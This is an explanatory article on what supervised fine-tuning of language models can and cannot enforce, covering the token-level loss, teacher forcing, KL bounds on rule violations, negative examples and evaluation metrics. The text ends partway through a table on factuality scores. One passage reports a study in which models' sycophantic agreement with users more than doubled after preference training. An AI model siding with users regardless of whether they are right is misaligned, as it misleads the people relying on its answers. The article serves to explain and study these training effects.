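# What supervised fine-tuning can and cannot enforce in language model outputs: long-range coherence, domain rules, truth and length

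## What does supervised fine-tuning train a model to do?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text well by training on a very large body of writing, and train it further on prompts paired with example answers. Each example answer, called a demonstration, is a text for the model to reproduce. People write some demonstrations and other models generate the rest. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for instance, describes data that experienced professionals created to represent knowledge work, alongside synthetic examples for instruction following, reasoning and coding.

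The most visible effect of SFT is that the model answers prompts. A base model, the product of the first training stage, only continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may go on to ask the same question about Germany and Italy, since quiz questions tend to come in lists. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a small exercise in fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on No Robots, a set of human-written demonstrations. At the start, the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

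SFT scores a model on one small piece of text at a time, but many of the qualities people want from an answer are whole-text properties, which a reader can judge only on the complete output. For example, when a hospital's assistant for patients writes an eight-page leaflet about a medicine, page seven must not contradict page two. The instruction "take one tablet three times a day" is good English, but it may conflict with a sentence five pages earlier. Every dose the leaflet states must also have been verified. And when a patient asks whether to take a tablet with food, the answer should be about a sentence long.

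### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Those pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or single characters. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which in current systems can exceed 100,000 entries, as it does for the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Given the text so far, called the prefix, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into a probability distribution over the next token, in which the probabilities add up to 1. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine those scores.

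A distribution over single tokens also fixes a distribution over whole answers. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of an answer, then

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for any distribution over texts.

To generate an answer, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until it draws a special end token or the text reaches the maximum length. An ordinary model has no separate control for length, so below that maximum, an answer's length depends on when the software draws the end token. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. At 1.0 the software uses the model's probabilities as they are, and lower values concentrate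 the draw on the most likely tokens.

Chat systems format conversations with a template. Special tokens mark whether text comes from the developer, the user or the assistant, and the last marker before generation opens the assistant's turn. SFT teaches the model to continue from that marker with an answer.

### The loss, and one training step

Training makes a number called the loss smaller. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, with one alteration. Write $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the tokens of a prompt followed by its demonstration, and let $m_t$ be 0 for tokens of the prompt and 1 for tokens of the demonstration. The loss is

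$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \log P_\theta(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}),$$

which training averages over many demonstrations. This is the next-token log-loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token of the demonstration, summed over its tokens. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

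The mask $m_t$ drops the prompt's tokens from the sum, although the model still conditions on them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model only has to produce the response, so computing the loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Lambert describes two conventions for conversations with several turns. Developers compute the loss on either the last assistant turn or every assistant turn, and they mask the user's turns in both cases.

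Suppose a patient asks "How should I take this tablet?" and the demonstration is "With food." The answer has four tokens, counting the full stop and the end token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token of the demonstration | Prefix after the question | Probability | Loss | 1 − probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With | (nothing) | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| food | With | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
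| full stop | With food | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| end token | With food. | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The loss for this demonstration is the sum, 3.44. The four probabilities multiply to 0.032, so sampling would produce exactly this answer about once in 31 attempts. Their average is 0.475, close to what has been measured for medical reasoning. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports the mean probability that models gave to the tokens of their training answers before SFT. It was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning, and 0.01 for a kind of text puzzle that the models had not seen in pretraining.

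In the second row, suppose the model's distribution after "With" is 0.5 for "food", 0.3 for "water", 0.1 for "milk" and 0.1 for all other tokens combined. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is that token's probability, minus 1 if it is the token in the demonstration. The derivative is therefore −0.5 for "food", +0.3 for "water" and +0.1 for "milk". Training moves scores against the derivative, so the score of "food" rises and the other scores fall. If one step changed the scores by exactly these amounts, the probability of "food" would rise from 0.50 to about 0.67 and that of "water" would fall from 0.30 to 0.18. With the other three rows unchanged, the model would then produce the whole demonstration about once in 23 attempts.

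Real steps are much smaller and act on the model's parameters. In the fine-tuning of OLMo 2, the learning rate, which scales each change, peaked at 0.00001, a thirtieth of its peak in pretraining, and each step combined 256 prompts. Because all tokens share the parameters, raising the probability of "food" here also alters the model's output for other questions. This is how a few thousand demonstrations can change behaviour on prompts that none of them contains.

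The last column of the table shows the size of the upward push on each demonstrated token. It is largest for "With", to which the model gave a low probability, and smallest for the full stop. Li and colleagues' criticism of the standard loss centres on this emphasis on improbable tokens. The downward pushes also depend on the model's probabilities. "Water" falls more than "milk" because the model gave it a higher probability, even though water would do the patient no harm and milk interferes with some antibiotics. The formula has no term for such consequences, so they affect training only through the choice of demonstrations.

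### The true prefix and the model's own

In the table, the prefix for the full stop is "With food", even though the model gave "food" only a 50% chance. In training, the model always predicts each token from the true preceding text of the demonstration, never from its own output, a procedure called teacher forcing. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out that however wrong a prediction is, the next input goes back to the true token. One practical reason for teacher forcing is that the computer can join the known answer to the question and compute the predictions for every position in a single pass, whereas generation needs a new step for each token.

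When the model is in use, it has no demonstration to follow, so each token it generates becomes part of the prefix for the next. If the software draws "milk" after "With", the next distribution depends on "With milk", a prefix that the demonstration does not contain. SFT does not train on what the model would have written from there. As *Controllable AI* (2026) puts it, the model's own generation "never enters the loss". *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) calls this a standard issue for models that generate token by token, and credits its description to Bengio and colleagues (2015) and Ranzato and colleagues (2015).

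For the hospital's assistant, the mismatch is small when the answer has four tokens. A leaflet has thousands, and by page seven the prefix is almost entirely the model's own writing. Errors can accumulate because the model continues from its own imperfect output. The mismatch would be harmless if the model reproduced the distribution of the demonstrations exactly, since its prefixes would then look like those in the demonstrations, but real models don't achieve this.

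### Where SFT stands among the stages of training

Language models usually go through pretraining, then SFT, then preference training and then reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, presents this order as standard, and the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 follow it. Preference training uses judgements of which of two or more answers is better, either through a learned reward model or directly, as in DPO. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and training raises the probability of the attempts that earn a high reward, for example because a program has confirmed the answer to a mathematics problem. Constrained decoding, by contrast, needs no training. As the model generates text, software blocks every token that would break a formal rule.

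Lambert describes SFT as a per-token update, whereas preference training tunes a model on complete responses and also shows it answers to avoid. The later stages may therefore be better suited to handling properties of the whole text. Lambert also reports how much data two well-documented recipes used at each stage. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the three-stage recipe, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, then comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on those comparisons. Two years later, the Tülu 3 team used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

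DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without SFT. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that R1-Zero's outputs contained self-checking and reflection but were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek added SFT, among other steps, to fix these problems in the released model, R1. SFT can also teach a model considerable skill when a stronger model has produced the demonstrations. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, and these outperformed its attempts to train small models directly with reinforcement learning.

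Newer recipes mix the stages more freely. The *DeepSeek-V4* team first trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then merged more than ten of them by training a single model to match their probabilities on texts that model had generated. Training on a model's own texts is called on-policy. The model learns from prefixes it wrote itself, which never happens in teacher forcing.

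Companies describe their deployed frontier models in less detail, but they report using several kinds of training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data, along with safety filters in the product itself. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it uses post-training and fine-tuning after pretraining, and that it pays crowd workers to choose between answers. OpenAI attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra to changes ranging from the pretraining data to how outputs are graded during reinforcement learning.

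A later training stage or an outside filter may therefore make up for a limit of the SFT objective. A fault in a finished model may also come from a stage other than SFT. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after each stage of its training for sycophantic agreement, which means siding with the user whether or not the user is right. The rate more than doubled between SFT and the end of preference training, and reinforcement learning did not remove the increase.

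## Can a loss on single tokens enforce a property of the whole text?

The loss in SFT scores one token at a time, but these scores add up to the negative log-probability of the whole answer. A model that fitted the demonstrations perfectly would therefore have their whole-text properties too, and problems arise only when the fit is imperfect. Researchers often give the token-by-token loss itself as the reason SFT cannot secure properties of a complete answer. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, for example, object in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* that SFT optimises next-token prediction under teacher forcing "rather than sequence-level behavior".

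### What a perfect fit reproduces

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Taking logarithms in the chain rule therefore gives

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x).$$

In the tablet example, the complete answer has a probability of 0.032, and the summed loss of 3.44 is the negative logarithm of that probability. Lowering the summed loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole demonstration. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats next-token training as maximum-likelihood estimation over complete sequences.

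A next-token distribution can carry information about later text. Suppose the hospital's writers put "There are three exceptions" only when they go on to list three. After "There are", the correct probability of "three" is then the share of answers with that beginning that go on to list three exceptions. A model that gets this probability right has, in effect, estimated how likely a list of three is to follow.

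Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. An energy-based model gives each complete answer a single score, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by a sum over all possible answers. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so computing that sum is infeasible. But every energy-based model has an exactly equivalent next-token model, in which each token's score includes a term for everything that could follow it. The lowest achievable loss is also the same for both. Explicitly converting an energy-based model would take exponential time, but training on prompts and answers doesn't require it. The proof assumes a model that can represent any function from prefixes to scores, which no real network can do.

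To see what the lowest loss implies, let $P$ be the distribution of the demonstrations for a prompt. The average loss over demonstrations splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(P)$ is the unpredictability of the demonstrations, which training cannot change. The KL divergence measures how poorly the model's distribution approximates that of the demonstrations. Its unit is the nat, the unit of information for natural logarithms, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

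The best possible model therefore writes every answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do. It contradicts itself as rarely as they do, and its answers are as long as theirs. It also copies their faults at the same rate. If 2% of the demonstrations state a dose without a source, 2% of the model's answers do too. A model that left out the source less often would have a higher loss.

Experiments on output diversity show fine-tuned models moving towards the rates in their data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures the ratio between the chance that two of a model's outputs match and the chance that two examples from the target data match. Some models began with too little variety and others with too much. SFT moved the median ratio towards 1 from both directions in all four models tested. The result covers only outputs that software could parse. Because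 it concerns variety, it is only indirect evidence that fine-tuned models also match the rate of rule violations in their data.

Training a model to match its demonstrators also limits the quality of its output. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, note that the objective rewards a model for assigning probability to all human demonstrations, including poor ones. They fine-tuned models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then asked people to compare the models' summaries with the originals. A model that wrote exactly as the users did would win half of these comparisons. A large supervised model won 43%, while a model a tenth of its size, trained further on human preferences, won 61%.

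Lowering the temperature can make a model follow a rule more often than the average demonstrator did. If compliance depends on a single choice between two tokens, and the model gives the token that breaks the rule a probability of 0.02, a temperature of 0.5 squares both tokens' probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The violation rate then falls from 2% to about 0.04%. The same setting increases the rate of a fault that is already the more likely choice, for example from 60% to 69%.

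### What an imperfect fit guarantees

No real model reaches a KL divergence of zero, but Rohatgi and colleagues give a guarantee for any score from 0 to 1 given to complete answers, for example for coherence or correctness. The model's average score is at least the demonstrators' average minus the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between their distributions. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrations' distribution exactly, that distance shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, however long the answers are. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and the guarantee can weaken as answers get longer.

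For a rule that the demonstrations never break, the KL divergence gives a simple limit. Let $G$ be the set of answers that obey the rule, so that $P(G) = 1$. Let $v$ be the probability that the model breaks it, so that $P_\theta(G) = 1 - v$, and let $d$ be the KL divergence of whole answers. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so

$$-d = \sum_{y \in G} P(y) \log \frac{P_\theta(y)}{P(y)} \le \log \sum_{y \in G} P_\theta(y) = \log(1 - v),$$

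where the first sum leaves out answers that the demonstrators never write. Rearranging gives

$$v \le 1 - e^{-d}.$$

No tighter limit follows from $d$ alone. If a model gives forbidden answers a total probability of $v$ and writes permitted ones in the same proportions as the demonstrators, each permitted answer is $1 - v$ times as likely from the model as from the demonstrators, so $d$ is exactly $-\log(1 - v)$.

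KL divergence, like the loss, adds up over the tokens of an answer. A model whose predictions are off by an average of 0.001 nats per token has these limits:

| Tokens in the answer | KL divergence of the whole answer | Highest possible violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 98% |

These figures are worst cases and do not predict how a model will behave. A model reaches them only if all of its discrepancy comes from breaking the rule, for instance by giving a forbidden token a probability of 0.1% at every position. Its chance of avoiding forbidden tokens for 1,000 tokens is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

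The same discrepancy can also be harmless. Suppose the demonstrators choose between "medicine" and "drug" equally often, and the model predicts 52% and 48%. This adds about 0.001 nats to the loss at that token. A model that made only errors of this kind, at every token of a long leaflet, would never break the rule. Both models would have the same loss and the same limit in the table.

The limit is also hard to lower by training. To guarantee at most one violation per thousand 1,000-token answers, the divergence would have to fall to about a millionth of a nat per token. Developers cannot calculate the divergence from the training loss, because they do not know how much of that loss is the entropy of the demonstrations.

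Faulty demonstrations raise the limit further. If 2% of them break the rule and the divergence is 0.1, the highest possible violation rate rises from 9.5% to about 15%.

### The loss does not depend on what an error costs

The loss depends only on the size of a model's discrepancy, but it matters greatly to a patient where the discrepancy falls. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one cause of the gap between the training objective and what people want. They write that maximum likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms.

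Suppose a leaflet has 300 tokens whose wording is a matter of style and one token that states the dose. Raising the probability of each stylistic token from 0.700 to 0.707 lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per token, or 3 nats in total. Raising the probability of the correct dose from 0.50 to 0.95 lowers the loss by only 0.64 nats, although it reduces the share of leaflets with the wrong dose from one in two to one in twenty. Even raising that probability from 0.50 to 1 would lower the loss by only 0.69 nats.

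With enough capacity, data and time, training will improve both the style and the doses. When one of these runs short, the sizes of the two contributions to the loss matter, because improving the style lowers the total more than improving the doses. The sizes also matter when developers compare two versions of a model by their loss, since the version with better style and worse doses can have the lower loss.

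Researchers disagree about which tokens the standard loss favours. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* argues that easy, frequent tokens use up most of the training signal before the model has learned the rare ones that decide whether the reasoning is correct. But Li and colleagues object to the loss's emphasis on improbable tokens. *Don't Force the Fit* likewise reports that improbable tokens in reasoning demonstrations are often just one way of phrasing a step, and that reducing their influence improves results.

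The two complaints are compatible because one improbable token gets a larger push than one easy token, but a text has far more easy tokens. In the leaflet, the dose gets a push of 0.50, while each of the 300 stylistic tokens gets 0.30. Neither the size of a push nor the number of tokens reflects how much an error would matter. Li and colleagues found that losses that give less weight to improbable tokens help only where the base model is already strong.

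If the demonstration says 5 mg and the model gives "5" a probability of 0.50, the loss is 0.69, whether the remaining probability lies on "4" or on "9". *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), which trains models to predict measurements by writing out digits, points out that the log-loss has no inherent notion of numeric distance. This is an advantage for that task, because quantities with a wide range of values do not dominate the training. For a dose, however, the size of the error matters. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes an additional loss that penalises the distance between the predicted number and the correct one, but this still does not distinguish a harmless difference of 1 mg from a dangerous one.

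### Demonstrations contain no negative examples

A demonstration shows what to write at each point, but not which departures from it are harmless and which are forbidden. In the tablet example, the training step lowered the probability of the harmless "water" more than that of "milk". More demonstrations would help only if they happened to cover the cases that matter. A sentence may be absent from 10,000 demonstrations because the hospital forbids it or because the subject never came up.

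Training on good answers can even make bad ones more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) took a dataset of paired answers and fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on only the answers people had preferred. The probability of the rejected answers, which the model never saw in training, rose along with that of the preferred answers and sometimes ended up higher. Both kinds of answer are replies in a dialogue, so learning to write such replies made both more likely.

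Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the effects of training on right and wrong answers to multiple-choice school science questions. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on correct answers raised its accuracy from 60% to 66%. The correct answers became more likely, but the probability of plausible wrong answers hardly fell. They then fine-tuned a second copy on wrong answers only and chose the option for which the first copy's log-probability exceeded the second's by the most, which raised accuracy to 81%. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one on average.

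Wrong answers to so few questions cannot have taught the model much science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge but also gave probability to other plausible answers. Their method compares ready-made options and is hard to use for generating text, so the gain may not be the same size for a leaflet.

Negative examples also matter in a theoretical result on a related problem. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that an algorithm usually cannot learn to recognise a model's false outputs if it sees only correct statements. If it sees statements labelled correct or incorrect, it can always learn to do so in the long run.

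A model may learn to imitate negative examples in its demonstrations even when they carry a warning. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested this by fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama model on insecure program code. Before fine-tuning, 16.7% of the model's programs had the security weaknesses being studied. Training on insecure code without comment raised the share to 83.3%. When every insecure example carried a label such as "DO NOT USE", the share was 76.7%, which was not significantly different from 83.3%. Every output from the model trained with warnings also contained the warning.

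That last detail fits the chain-rule argument. The demonstrations consisted of a warning followed by insecure code, and the model learned to write both in that order. The next-token loss trains the model to reproduce the warning like any other text. The experiment covers only small models and one kind of content, and larger models may make more use of such labels.

An answer known to be wrong can still be a useful positive example in SFT. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 worked solutions that all had wrong final answers. The model then scored 41.67% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 10% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning on the same number of solutions with correct answers gave 52.75%. Most steps in a wrong solution are evidently worth imitating, and labeling the whole answer wrong does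 not show which steps are mistaken.

### Unlikelihood training

An early attempt to give the loss negative examples came from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. The language models of the time repeated themselves badly. When the software always picked the most likely token, 43% of the word sequences in a typical continuation were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Welleck and colleagues blamed the likelihood objective and added a second term to it:

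$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log P_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - P_\theta(c \mid s_{<t})\right).$$

Here $s_{<t}$ is the prefix, $C_t$ is the set of unwanted tokens for this position, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. If $\alpha$ is 1 and "milk" is in the set, it adds 0.11 to the loss when its probability is 0.1 and 0.69 when its probability is 0.5. The penalty approaches zero as the probability does.

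At each position, the unwanted tokens were all those that had already appeared in the text, except the correct one. A second version let the model write a continuation and penalised each token that belonged to a repeated sequence. This trained the model on its own output and substantially reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates. Both versions reduced repetition without making the model's predictions noticeably worse, and human judges preferred the results to those of the popular sampling methods.

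The method suited repetition because a simple program can find repeats. No program that simple can detect wrong uses of "milk", which is forbidden with some antibiotics and harmless with many other medicines. For most properties of the hospital's leaflet, somebody has to supply the negative examples.

Later researchers used human preferences to choose which examples to penalize. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) tested a baseline that raised the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one. On summaries and dialogue, it generally produced meaningless text. Unlike the 2019 formula, this baseline lowers a log-probability, which can fall without limit. Training can therefore always reduce the loss by making the rejected answer even less likely, whatever this does to the rest of the model's output.

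The 2019 formula has a different weakness at high probabilities. According to *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), the penalty grows without limit as the probability of an unwanted token approaches 1. A bad answer contains commas and spaces that the model predicts with near certainty and that have nothing to do with the error, and penalising them destabilises training. A comma with a probability of 0.99 adds 4.6 to the loss, about forty times as much as the milk.

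More controlled methods also train on bad answers. Hong and colleagues add a term to the SFT loss that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers. *NFT* (2025) trains a model on both its right and wrong solutions, and performs about as well as leading reinforcement-learning algorithms such as GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. NFT and GRPO are mathematically equivalent when all the answers come from the current model. Much of the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning therefore depends on whether training uses the model's own failures.

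### What SFT enforces well

SFT is most dependable for properties that every demonstration shows in the same way, such as the format of an answer, its register (plain and polite language for patients, for example) and the recognition of what kind of task a prompt sets. Every demonstration pushes the model in the same direction on these properties, whereas the correct dose changes from one medicine to the next. The prefix also usually makes the right choice clear. After two bold headings, for example, a model can learn to predict with near certainty that the third will be bold.

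Reinforcement learning often depends on this ability. *What Broke & Why* describes an agent that answers questions by searching. The agent had to be fine-tuned on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, because its output was otherwise too malformed to grade. According to the book, imitation can teach anything that people can demonstrate, but nothing that they can only judge.

A stronger claim is that fine-tuning teaches little else. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this view by citing findings that about a thousand examples can be enough to align a model and that SFT changes mainly the probabilities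 of stylistic tokens.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis leaves terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so supporters and critics test different things. Critics have shown that on many tasks, performance levels off only after substantial fine-tuning or other post-training. A model may learn the format of a task from a few hundred examples and still have much to learn about the task itself.

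Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested how little SFT has to teach if reinforcement learning follows. They used a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and school-level arithmetic word problems. With reinforcement learning alone, the model solved 35% of the test problems within two attempts, and its reasoning was poorly formatted. Fine-tuning on correct worked solutions beforehand raised this to 60.71%. They then replaced those solutions with eight three-line demonstrations that had the right format but wrong sums. One gave 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. After the same reinforcement learning, the model reached 69.30%.

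Without reinforcement learning, the content of the demonstrations mattered a great deal, and SFT passed on their errors along with their format. A model fine-tuned on correct solutions solved 43.61% of the problems. As Misra and colleagues replaced more of the solutions with faulty ones, accuracy fell steadily, to an average of 13.80% when all were faulty.

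## How can you tell whether a model's outputs have the property you want?

During fine-tuning, developers usually track the validation loss, which is the next-token log-loss on demonstrations held back from training. They often report it as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the average loss is the same as if the model gave equal probability to ten tokens, one of them correct, at every step.

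Both numbers take little compute, but they are poor evidence about a property of the whole text. Both use teacher forcing, so they do not test text that the model writes itself. Both also average over thousands of tokens, so a single error, such as a wrong dose, barely changes either number.

### Perplexity as evidence

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) tested how well perplexity reflects errors in text that a model writes itself. They used a small version of GPT-2 (2019) and treated a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as the ideal writer. On true prefixes, the model's average error per token had a correlation of 0.9997 with the logarithm of perplexity, as expected, since one is a linear function of the other. The correlation was only 0.40 on prefixes the model had written itself.

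The amount of repetition also depended heavily on how the software chose tokens. When it always took the most likely token, 90% of the four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 19% under ordinary sampling and 3% in human text. The model's perplexity is the same with both methods, because measuring it doesn't involve choosing tokens.

GPT-2 is long out of date, but *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a class of models that includes most current designs. If a model can copy one endless pattern of 0s and 1s correctly and confidently at every length, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. The paper tested Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, on a string of all 0s and a string that ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, their perplexities converged, while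 the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply.

Perplexity also depends on both accuracy and confidence. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Its average loss is 0.47. A second model answers only 85% correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 0.80. Its average loss is 0.43, so a developer who chose the model with the lower perplexity would pick the less accurate one.

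The link between perplexity and performance can be very weak. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with one or four billion parameters and found almost no correlation between validation perplexity and task accuracy after post-training. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared ways of compressing models for financial work. Perplexity on general text ranked the compressed models correctly for classification but not for numerical questions. One compression method preserved much of the classification performance but lost most of the accuracy on numerical questions.

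Some researchers instead use a second model to compute the perplexity of finished outputs. This tests the model's own writing, but it favours predictable text. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities in a set of samples. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) describes a model whose outputs had 4.6 times lower perplexity than another model's but were judged no better in quality, and often repeated chunks of sensible sentences.

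### When the loss predicts success

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, examine when cross-entropy, another name for the expected log-loss, predicts success at a task. They propose a different quantity, the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim P}\left[\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_\theta(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

Here $P$ is the demonstrators' distribution and $P_\theta$ is the model's. The coverage profile is the share of the demonstrators' answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to write than the demonstrators are, so lower is better. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of $P/P_\theta$ over the demonstrators' answers. A few answers that the model almost never writes can make that average very large, but they add only their small share to the coverage profile.

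Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers from a model and keeps the best one, and coverage determines whether it works. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that coverage sometimes got worse during training while the KL divergence kept improving. For large $N$, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did. The final KL divergence also grew in proportion to answer length, whereas coverage did not depend on length.

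The KL divergence $d$ of whole answers gives only a weak guarantee, $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le d / (\log N - 1)$. For a long leaflet with a divergence of 4 nats, $N$ must exceed $10^{17}$ to bring the bound down to 0.1. Chen and colleagues' main theorem helps explain why models do much better than this. It gives a bound on coverage after next-token training that does not depend explicitly on length, if some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrations' distribution exactly.

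They also propose a tournament for choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Each checkpoint is compared with every other, and a program counts the held-out answers to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph task, the tournament selected better checkpoints for best-of-N sampling than choosing by lowest KL divergence did.

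A model with good coverage can produce good answers, but it may still produce bad ones often. With a divergence of 1 nat, a model can break a rule in up to 63% of its answers even if the demonstrators never do. In that worst case, each permitted answer is only 2.7 times less likely from the model than from the demonstrators, so the coverage at $N = 4$ is perfect. A hospital that sends out the model's first answer would have a violation rate of 63%, which it could discover only by sampling answers and checking them.

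### Checks that a program can run

A program can test some properties exactly. It can count words, confirm that every required heading is present, or search for banned phrases. It gives the same result every time it checks the same text, and it uses so little compute that developers can check many thousands of outputs.

An exact check can still measure the wrong thing. Arora and colleagues also counted how often a token had already occurred among the preceding 128 tokens, and found 44% for GPT-2's most repetitive setting and 43% for human text. The excess repetition showed up only when they counted longer sequences. Likewise, a leaflet can have a correctly formatted "Dose" heading above a wrong dose, so structure and content need separate scores.

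### Claim-by-claim factuality scores

Researchers usually measure truth by splitting an answer into short claims and checking each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores a model by the average share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. It tests this on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. All claims count equally, so a wrong dose in a leaflet would lower the score no more than a wrong company address. The score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by writing less. The average also leaves out prompts that the model declines to answer.

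SAFE, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends the method to other subjects. A language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, removes irrelevant claims and checks the rest against Google results. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) argues that SAFE removes some claims worth checking and extracts others that can't be checked, such as opinions. Their metric extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to make them clear. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons, although Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money.

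SAFE and VeriScore also measure recall. Let $C$ be the number of claims in an answer, $S$ the number that the evidence supports and $K$ the number expected in a complete answer. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K},$$

and $F_1@K$ is 0 if no claim has support. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes 10 verifiable claims, of which 8 have support, and $K$ is 16. Precision is 8/10 = 0.80, recall is 8/16 = 0.50, and $F_1@K$ is 0.80/1.30 = 0.62. The table compares this answer with a shorter and a longer one.

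| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at K = 16 | F1 at K = 16 | F1 at K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
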